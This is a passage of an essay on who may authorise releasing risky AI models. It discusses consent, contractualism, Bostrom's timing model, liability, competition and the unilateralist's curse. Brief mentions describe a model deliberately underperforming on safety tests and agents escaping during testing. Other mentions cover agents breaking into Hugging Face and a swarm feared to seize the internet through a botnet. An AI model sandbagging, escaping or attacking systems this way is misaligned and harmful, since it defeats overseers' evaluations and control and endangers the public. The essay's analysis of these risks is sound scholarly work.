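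Widespread use of a model does not amount to public consent to its risks either. Customers who accept its terms accept them only for themselves, and their use is weak evidence that even they consent to the wider danger. Refusing to use the model does not make a person any less likely to die in an accident it causes, whereas a patient can avoid the risks of an operation by refusing it. A person may therefore use the model because it is helpful and still object to its release.

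### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism replaces actual consent with a test of justification. An act is permissible only if no one could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, explains that the natural way to apply this test is to compare individual complaints. Someone can reasonably reject a principle if her complaint against it is stronger than anyone else's would be against an alternative.

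Trivial complaints, however many, do not together outweigh a serious one. In Scanlon's example, Jones is suffering very painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. They should do so however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers.

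Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint is when the harm is uncertain. Johann Frick and others defend an *ex ante* version, on which a small chance of death gives a person only a weak complaint. Michael Otsuka and others defend an *ex post* version, which also counts the complaints of the eventual victims.

Otsuka illustrates the difference with a choice between two ways of averting a disaster. In the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, loses a leg. In the second, exactly one of 40 million Californians, selected at random, dies. On the *ex ante* view, each Californian can complain only of a 1 in 40 million chance of death, which is like the risk of crossing a road, so the authorities should save Bob's leg. Otsuka thinks this is the wrong choice, because one Californian will certainly die and death is worse than losing a leg.

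Steuwer takes a position between the two. If a hidden genetic trait already determines which Californian will die, he thinks this person has a full complaint, even though nobody can name her. If the wheel picks the victim at random, nobody can complain of more than a 1 in 40 million risk. An AI release often can't be clearly matched to either case. A model may already contain the flaw that will cause an accident, in which case the estimate of 1 in 10,000 reflects the testers' ignorance rather than real chance.

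The example release, unlike the roulette case, will probably have no victim. Some *ex post* contractualists would therefore ignore the victim's complaint, since nobody can be sure that there will be a victim. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on certainty. If the roulette wheel had a minute chance of killing nobody, they would ignore the victim's complaint there too, although hardly anything had changed. He suggests that *ex post* contractualists should discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that she comes to no harm. The table applies this discount to the example release and to a release with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

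| | Example release | 1 per cent risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person dies | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that whoever is worst off dies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 80 million |

*Ex ante* contractualism easily permits the example release. A person who gains nothing from the model can complain of a 1 in 80 billion chance of death, but a student who would lose a good tutor has a stronger complaint against forbidding the release. On the *ex post* version, the worst-off person's complaint is 8 million times as strong, and a good tutor may no longer outweigh it. A cure for a fatal disease still would, so even this version does not rule out the release. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a version that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people live under, which would also give some weight to the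 exposure of those who survive.

When the risk is extinction, the two versions no longer disagree. Either everyone dies or nobody does, so whoever turns out worst off had the same 1 in 100 chance of dying as everyone else. Each person has a serious complaint under both versions, so one might expect contractualism to condemn the release.

Contractualism does not clearly forbid the release, because it compares people's complaints one at a time and never counts the 80 million expected deaths as a total. Suppose the model would certainly save one patient who will otherwise die this year. Her complaint against forbidding the release is stronger than anyone's complaint about a 1 per cent chance of death, so the simple comparison would let a company risk the whole of humanity for a single patient. Few people would accept that. Contractualists can avoid this result by letting numbers count when all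 the complaints are serious, or by recognising other objections to extinction, such as the loss of one's children and of everything later generations would have done. They then need some way to decide how much these things weigh, which the comparison of individual complaints does not supply.

### From a justified release to a right to decide

If contractualists did find a principle that permits the example release and that nobody could reasonably reject, the release would be justifiable to each person. But the five executives would have no more right to decide on it than you have to invest your friend's savings. The fact that people would have agreed doesn't mean that they did, and Rogers and colleagues report Hansson's doubt that a hypothetical contract can bind anyone.

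Somebody also has to judge whether the principle applies. Perhaps nobody can reject a release with great benefits and a risk of 1 in 10,000, but people can disagree about whether a particular release fits that description. If the executives make that judgement, the public depends on their honesty and skill, even though the principle is sound.

Scanlon's test also applies to principles about who decides. Someone at risk could object to a rule that lets a developer decide for everyone whenever it thinks the benefits are sufficient. She could say that the developer profits from approving the release, and that another workable procedure would give her more say. Her complaint seems stronger than the developer's complaint about losing some of its freedom, at least when the risk is grave. Contractualism can therefore rule out some ways of deciding. But several procedures might survive the test,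 such as a national regulator, an international body or a vote, and people would still have to establish one by law or treaty.

### The conclusion that nobody may now decide

Without individual consent, a fair practice or a body with authority over everyone at risk, perhaps nobody is now entitled to authorise the gravest risks. Häggström comes close to this conclusion. He asks the reader to imagine a taxi ride with two family members towards a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sensible passenger would refuse.

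Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, far more is at stake than a few lives and five minutes, and Altman has not asked the people exposed to the risk. Häggström thinks all three oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver. The failure to ask clearly does, and the lack of a reliable estimate does if people should be cautious about risks whose size they do not know. It is less clear that the higher stakes do, because the benefits of a useful model are also much greater than five minutes saved. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that does not show the decision was right.

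Häggström finds a precedent in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The project went ahead, and scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. OpenAI used similar language when it released GPT-4 in 2023, reporting that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that fully understanding such risks would need further research.

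The report that Häggström quotes is dated 1946, after the Trinity test, so those in charge cannot have read its last sentence before they went ahead. But it shows that the physicists still considered their argument incomplete a year later. Trinity is a better precedent for the question of authority than for the size of the risk. A few people working in secret accepted what they thought was a small chance of ending the world, and the rest of humanity had no chance to refuse. Those few had the excuse of a world war, and their government had authorised the project, but no government could accept that risk on behalf of people in other countries.

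How large a risk of extinction anyone could accept is a separate question. Häggström does not insist on zero, because even crossing a street might conceivably start a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. A one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He does not conclude from this alone that such a risk is forbidden, because philosophers have never agreed on whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. Also counting the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in future would raise the expected loss to 10 billion lives. Häggström thinks there is no need to count them, since a danger to everyone now alive is reason enough to act.

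The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He put his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure of his own but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. That estimate is open to dispute, and he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their current tests can show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model could deliberately do badly on them.

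The Faust parameter measures only the risk that one person would accept. Aaronson is free to accept a 2 per cent chance of his own death, but an AI release would impose the same risk on someone whose limit is one in a million, and neither has a right to set the other's limit.

Applying such a limit to each release separately is also dangerous. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be about 49 per cent (0.98^35), and the leading companies could together reach that number quickly. The total risk could be lower if the releases share the same dangers, or higher if later models are more dangerous. Keeping the total below 2 per cent over 35 releases would limit each one to a risk of about 1 in 1,700. Somebody would then have to divide the allowance among competing companies, and no company's safety framework can do that,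 because each covers only that company's own models.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also has "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* objects that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent.

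The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among them the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates.

The statement requires both that scientists be confident superintelligence is safe and that the public agree to it. The public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist were convinced it was safe, perhaps because people did not want to live in the world it would create. The statement's proposed ban would also cover development, so a company could not build such a system and then ask for permission to release it. That is sensible if the system might escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did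 in 2026.

But "buy-in" is much vaguer than consent. The statement does not specify how large a majority would count as strong, which countries' people would be included or who would declare the condition met. The 50,000 signatures cannot meet it alone, since they represent fewer than 1 in 100,000 people worldwide. The ban would not cover the example release unless the model were superintelligent, so the statement does not settle who may authorise releases that carry the ordinary risks of frontier AI.

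### The people who would die during a delay

Both Häggström and the statement treat not building superintelligence as the safe choice until people agree otherwise. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI, disputes this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them.

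At that rate, ordinary causes kill 80 million people in about 470 days, which equals the expected death toll of a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Superintelligence would not end these deaths at once, since new treatments take time to test and distribute. But if it did, delaying it by 16 months to remove the 1 per cent risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The comparison shows that a delay has victims too, and nobody has asked for their consent either.

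Bostrom's simplest model considers only the life expectancy of people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the risk of immediate extinction is *x*, launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33 per cent.

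Of course, the choice is seldom between now and never, and waiting allows time for safety research. In Bostrom's model of timing, the best delay *t* is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The idea behind it is to wait only while research reduces the risk of catastrophe fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the formula recommends waiting about nine years when the risk starts at 50 per cent, about eight months when it starts at 20 per cent, and not at all when it starts at 1 per cent. With a starting risk of 1 per cent, any wait is worthwhile only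 if research would cut the risk by more than about 90 per cent a year.

Bostrom also tries versions in which people value distant years less or dislike gambling with their lives, and these usually favour somewhat longer delays. He thinks a pause would be most useful late, once a system exists and researchers can test it directly, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a pause could backfire by moving the work to less scrupulous developers, requiring oppressive enforcement or becoming a permanent ban.

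He denies that any policy follows from this analysis alone. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he stressed that it left out other important factors, including the interests of future generations. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless summarised the argument in issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI* under a heading that read "so we should go for it".

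In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He believes most people would think an offer of a thousand years of life mad if it came with even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone. Bostrom could answer that people may misjudge their own interests, but Häggström regards acting on that answer as an unacceptable kind of paternalism when a mistake would kill everyone.

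Bostrom's comparison with surgery supports Häggström here. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has no right to operate if the patient refuses. Patients can refuse for reasons unrelated to life expectancy, and people may likewise care more about their grandchildren's future or the survival of humanity than about their own extra years. Even if Bostrom's figures were right and the operation were a good bet for the average patient, that would not give anyone the right to perform it on 8 billion people at once.

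Average life expectancy also does not measure how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the share of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. Launching would then raise average life expectancy even if it were certain to kill 96 per cent of people, provided the other 4 per cent went on to live for 1,400 years. Contractualism is meant to rule out this sort of reasoning, in which very large gains to some people make up for the deaths of others.

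Requiring consent does not clearly favour delay, however. A gravely ill 80-year-old may die without superintelligence and could reasonably accept a high risk to get it soon, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for it to become safer. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch. No date would suit everyone, and a rule that requires unanimous agreement before a launch would let the 20-year-old block the 80-year-old's best chance of survival.

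Defenders of the rule can reply that disease kills the 80-year-old, whereas a developer who launches too early kills the 20-year-old, and most people think killing is worse than failing to save. This is a strong reply to the claim that a company must build superintelligence, but a weaker defence of a ban, because a government that enforces a ban not only fails to save people but also stops others from trying.

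The people who decide when to release an AI have a personal interest in the timing. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. An ageing executive with no money at stake might therefore sincerely judge a launch worthwhile when it would be a bad bet for most young people.

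## The view that the developer may decide

Companies launch most products without asking the public. A software firm needs no licence to sell a new spreadsheet, although a bug in it could ruin somebody. Defenders of the developer's right to decide think the same default should apply to AI models. On their view, the five executives in the example release need no mandate from the 8 billion people at risk, because they are using a freedom that everyone has, and anyone who wants to stop them has to give a reason.

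### Freedom to act until someone shows harm

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer calls this default "permissionless innovation". He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will seriously harm society, and that the law should deal with most problems as they appear. The opposite default is the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show first that a product is safe. Thierer thinks a society that plans around the worst cases will never see the best ones, because nobody can foresee what people will do with an invention.

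History gives this view some support. Tim Berners-Lee opened the World Wide Web to the public in 1991 without a regulator's approval. He could hardly have described its benefits in an application, because other people had yet to invent most of its uses. Requiring permission also favours firms that can afford to apply for it. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for regulation in November 2025, the libertarian magazine Reason objected that he conveniently wanted the kind Anthropic could afford (*Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, 2025).

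But companies also sold leaded petrol for decades without having to show that it was safe, and it poisoned children. Learning from mistakes works when people can survive them, notice them and put them right. If a company publishes a model's parameters, so that anyone can run a copy, nobody can recall it. The historical record is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because people can consult it only if no earlier technology has killed everyone.

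The rule is also unclear about what counts as showing harm. Before the example release, there is only an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000. If critics have to point to actual victims, they must wait for the 1,000 deaths. If an estimate is enough, somebody has to judge whether it is high enough. Thierer's exception for compelling cases leaves that judgement to legislators, regulators and courts, so his principle lets the developer release by default but allows them to overrule it.

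### What the company owns and what it knows

A company that trains a model owns it, and owners may normally use or sell their property as they like. This is a good reason to let a company keep a model to itself, but a much weaker reason to let it release one, because its property rights don't extend to the people the release puts at risk. Car owners, for example, don't get to decide how fast they may drive past a school.

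Developers also know their models better than outsiders do, and they can act faster than a legislature. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares advanced AI development to a military campaign. Nobody can run a campaign by issuing regulations, so field commanders have to use their judgement, and he expects AI executives to need similar discretion. But a field commander holds a commission from a government, which decided to fight the war and can dismiss her. Her knowledge explains why the government let her decide, but her right to decide comes from the commission. AI executives have the knowledge but no such commission, so the comparison doesn't show that they have the right to decide.

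Developers' knowledge is also incomplete. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects coming models to have transformative new capabilities but does not know what they will be. "We may not be testing for them today," he wrote in November 2026 (quoted in David Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

### Liability for the harm

Liability could let companies decide without official approval while making them take other people's losses into account. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, the accident in the example would cost the company $10 billion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of it would cost $1 million on average. The company would release the model only if it expected to earn more than that. It would also pay for any safeguard that cost less than the damages the safeguard would prevent on average.

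Liability works only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. If a company with $2 billion in assets takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of causing $10 billion in harm, it stands to lose only $200,000 on average, a fifth of the expected harm it imposes. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It gets worse as the possible disaster gets bigger. At $10 million per death, the damages for killing everyone would be $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year, and no one would be alive to sue.

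Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover the largest. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages against a developer whose small accident shows it was running a much larger, uninsurable risk. The developer would then pay for the larger risk before it led to a disaster that the courts might not survive. His proposal is the best answer to the problem, but it works only if a smaller accident comes first and its victims can prove which model caused their injuries.

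Even if a company could pay for all the harm a release caused, liability would not show that the decision to release belonged to the company. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed contrasted property rules with liability rules, two of the ways the law protects entitlements. Under a property rule, nobody may take what is yours unless you agree to a price. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without your consent and pay what a court thinks it is worth. The law usually protects a house with a property rule, so a stranger cannot take yours without your consent, even by paying its full value.

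The argument from liability depends on the assumption that your safety from AI accidents has only the weaker protection. That may be sensible for small risks, since drivers could never bargain with every pedestrian. But somebody has to choose it on behalf of the people at risk, and a company cannot do so by promising to pay compensation.

### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes a different basis for the developer's authority, which is worldwide share ownership. Under his model, open global investment, one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI capable enough to transform the economy, jobs and national security. People and governments everywhere could buy shares, including rivals of the host country, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product,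 but would promise not to seize the company.

Bostrom argues that existing property law is better tested than any institution invented for AGI, and that foreign investors would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned. He also thinks such a company would represent the world better than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's population who are not American.

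He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when very few people have everything. He puts global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and an American project in which every citizen had an equal stake at about 0.96. Open investment is more equal on this measure, but both figures are close to the maximum, while giving one vote to each person at risk would score 0.

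Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He replies that they would plausibly have even less under most realistic alternatives, and that governments or charities could buy shares for them. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers nationalisation, but it does not explain why wealthier people should get more votes when the risk in the example falls equally on everyone.

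Wide ownership may also leave the same people in control of a company. Bostrom illustrates how a company could separate profits from votes by describing three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests that founders could hold those with the most votes. Anthropic's founders, for example, kept just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public.

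Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo" and says he has no great conviction that it is right. Its main advantage is that companies and governments could adopt it immediately. The developer also has less authority under this model than it first seems, because the host government can overrule it. An investor in Kenya would have a small vote in the company but none in the government that decides whether the company's products are safe enough.

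### The argument from competition

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted that Congress had not required commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves.

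Amodei's answer does not prove that he lacks the right to make these decisions, since nobody elects the head of a drug company either. But he did not claim that right on the basis of ownership or expertise. He defends building frontier models mainly by pointing to what would happen if careful companies did not build them. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Companies can make the same kind of argument about a single release. If a careless rival will release a dangerous model anyway, a careful company seems to do no harm by releasing a safer one first.

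Whether that is true depends on how the rival responds. Suppose the rival's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the accident, ten times the risk of the example release. If the careful company's model replaces it, the risk falls by 90%. But if the rival releases its model too, the public faces a combined risk of about 11 in 10,000 and would have been safer if the careful company had not released. The careful release reduces the total risk only if it cuts the risk from the rival by more than 10%, either by making the rival less likely to release or by making its model safer.

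In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he believes that a careful company makes its rivals safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

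Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this admission undermines the strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic's racing makes others race, and that its standards are too low to make up for this. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's evidence that rivals copy good practices is plausible, but it comes from his own experience of recruitment and does not show how much safer the rivals' models became.

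Any company that thinks it is more careful than another can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they all release their models. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the result as a system in which each company, acting in good faith, moves faster than any of them thinks wise.

### Whether necessity gives a right or an excuse

If a careful company really would reduce the total risk by releasing its model, it might claim that necessity gives it the right to do so. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. Most people think she did the right thing, so she has more than an excuse, which would mean that she did wrong but does not deserve blame.

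Still, her permission to use the cabin lasts only as long as the storm and covers only what she needs to survive. It does not put her in charge of the cabin, and she should pay for the furniture. Likewise, necessity could justify a particular release when every alternative is more dangerous, but it could not give five executives a standing right to approve whichever models they consider necessary.

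The permission is also weaker for someone who helped cause the emergency. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments will find it harder to slow down. The competition is real, but each company adds to the pressure the others give as their reason for continuing.

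The hiker should have telephoned the owner if she could. A company that appeals to necessity should likewise look for a way to keep competitive pressure from determining its decisions, and in late 2026 two of the leading companies publicly proposed ways to do this.

### Pacing and common limits

In his September essay, Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of them could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

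Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to adopt only the first of these on its own. He wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time.

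Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier AI development. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be a much smaller change, because a model can do harm before its release. Neither of the governments whose help Amodei most needed welcomed the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

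Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In his November essay, he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is an important promise, but the company itself would judge when the condition was met.

Pachocki's proposal, published on 22 November, is more specific about what to limit. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. A successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning might count as enough progress.

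Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* words or parts of words that actually come next, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

A lower figure means better prediction. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If the figures use natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations, compared with about 2 for a model at 0.7.

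The measure would be hard to use as a shared limit. Pachocki acknowledges that developers test on different data and that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Manheim adds that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total of 1.2 per word. If one splits a word into 1.2 pieces on average and the other into 1.6, their figures per piece are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second would seem much closer to the limit. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but not the two problems Pachocki acknowledges.

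Altman endorsed the proposal. But Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement or public reply from other companies. OpenAI did put itself at an immediate disadvantage by publishing its figures, which showed competitors where it stood.

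These proposals make the appeal to necessity more credible, because both men are at least looking for a way out of the race. They also weaken the claim that each developer may decide for itself, since both think separate decisions are producing the wrong pace. A limit agreed among the companies would be safer than none, but the rest of the public would still have no vote on it.

### The unilateralist's curse

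Letting developers decide separately can go wrong even if every one of them is honest and wants only what is best for the world. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on her own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

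Suppose that five developers could each release a similar model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates the net benefit and releases the model if the estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. A single release is enough to cause the harm, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less.

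If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly releasing the model, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, each developer's chance of error, is 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of five developers errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. For ten developers it is 65 per cent. The risk to the public therefore grows with the number of developers, even if each is as careful as before. A desire for profit would increase the risk further. If it raised each developer's chance of error to 20 per cent, the figure for five developers would be 67 per cent.

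Vetoes have the opposite effect, because one mistaken objection can block a good model. If five developers must all agree before anyone releases a good model, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will object. The table compares three rules, assuming the same independent 10 per cent error rate for both good and harmful models.

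| Rule for five developers | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a good model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Wrongly approving a release can be worse than wrongly vetoing one, because a company cannot undo a release that causes a catastrophe. After a mistaken veto, it can submit the model again, although people who needed the model may die in the meantime. Vetoes therefore make most sense for the gravest risks, and majority decisions for risks that are smaller or easier to reverse.

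Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference, lists three remedies: a group procedure for making the decision, discussion before anyone acts, and a norm of deferring to the rest of the group. Discussion helps because one developer may know about a danger that the others have missed. But competitors keep secrets, and competition law may limit what they can agree to.

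A developer could also correct for the curse by itself, as a sensible bidder lowers her bid. To bring the chance of a wrongful release back to 10 per cent, each of five developers would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2.1 per cent. If four did so and the fifth ignored the problem, the chance would fall only to 17 per cent, and most of the remaining risk would come from the fifth.

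Deferring to the group can also do harm, because the group may be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent. It replies to Bostrom and colleagues, and quotes their concession that history does not clearly support their principle. Many reformers and inventors would have achieved nothing if they had waited for their peers to agree. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but a weaker reason to let one company release a model that could kill people everywhere, since an unpopular idea can be tested and dropped if it turns out to be bad.

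The calculations also assume that the developers' mistakes are independent, but developers use similar tests and hire from one another, so they may all miss the same danger. If their mistakes were identical, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10 per cent under every rule in the table, and a vote would be no safer than letting any one of them decide. A vote would also do little about their shared interest in selling models, which pushes them all towards release.

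## The view that only a public authority may decide

Some philosophers and lawyers think that only a public authority, meaning a legislature or a body acting on its instructions, may decide what risks powerful AI can impose on the public. Public bodies already set speed limits, which bind even the drivers who disagree with them. On this view, the five executives in the example release could be honest, careful and even correct about the model, and still have no right to decide for 8 billion people, because they act for a company and not for the public.

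Defenders of this view give three reasons for it. Kantians think private people cannot settle one another's rights. Civic republicans think nobody should have unchecked power over other people's safety. Democratic theorists think equals who disagree should decide together.

### Private judgement and public rights

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that one person's will cannot make law for everyone else. Suppose two farmers disagree in good faith about where the boundary between their fields is. If the stronger one fences the other out, he subjects her to his private judgement, even if the fence is in the right place. She would have just as good a claim to move it. Only a decision on behalf of both can settle the matter without putting one at the other's mercy. Kantians call the will behind such a decision "omnilateral", meaning that it belongs to everyone, while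 the will of one party is "unilateral". The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who developed the argument in *Force and Freedom* (2009), stresses that it does not depend on people being selfish, because well-meaning people also disagree about what they owe one another and none of them has the standing to settle it for the rest.

The right not to be put in danger has an unclear boundary too. Almost everyone agrees that you may make toast and may not play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger, but the idea of a right doesn't settle whether a company may take a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. If its executives approve a release with that risk, they set the boundary by their own judgment, and everyone else has to live with it. The argument also offers a solution to the problem of paralysis. On this view, making toast wrongs nobody because the law allows everyone to do it on the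 same terms, so philosophers don't need to find a threshold of acceptable risk that holds before there is any law.

Chiara Cordelli, in *The Privatized State*, applies Kant's argument to governments that hand public work, such as running prisons or schools, to private organisations. She argues that this recreates the defects of life without a state, including undue dependence on others, and calls privatisation a "regression to the state of nature", a phrase Anna Stilz quotes in her *Book Review*. According to Elena Icardi's essay, also called *The Privatized State*, Cordelli thinks people's rights and duties take effect only when they come from a process in which everyone has taken part with equal authority.

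Governments never ran frontier AI, so they have not privatised it, and the complaint about privatisation does not directly apply. In a review of Cordelli's book, Volokh (2024) observes that many supposedly fundamental critiques of privatisation are not really about privatisation. The Kantian objection can still apply to AI, because it opposes anyone settling other people's rights unilaterally, whether or not the state used to do so.

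### Power over other people's safety

Republicans, in the philosophical sense, think that you are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you. Their standard example of someone who lacks this freedom is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him but could whenever he chose. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, calls this condition domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, quotes a passage in which he writes that freedom requires open doors and also "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without cost.

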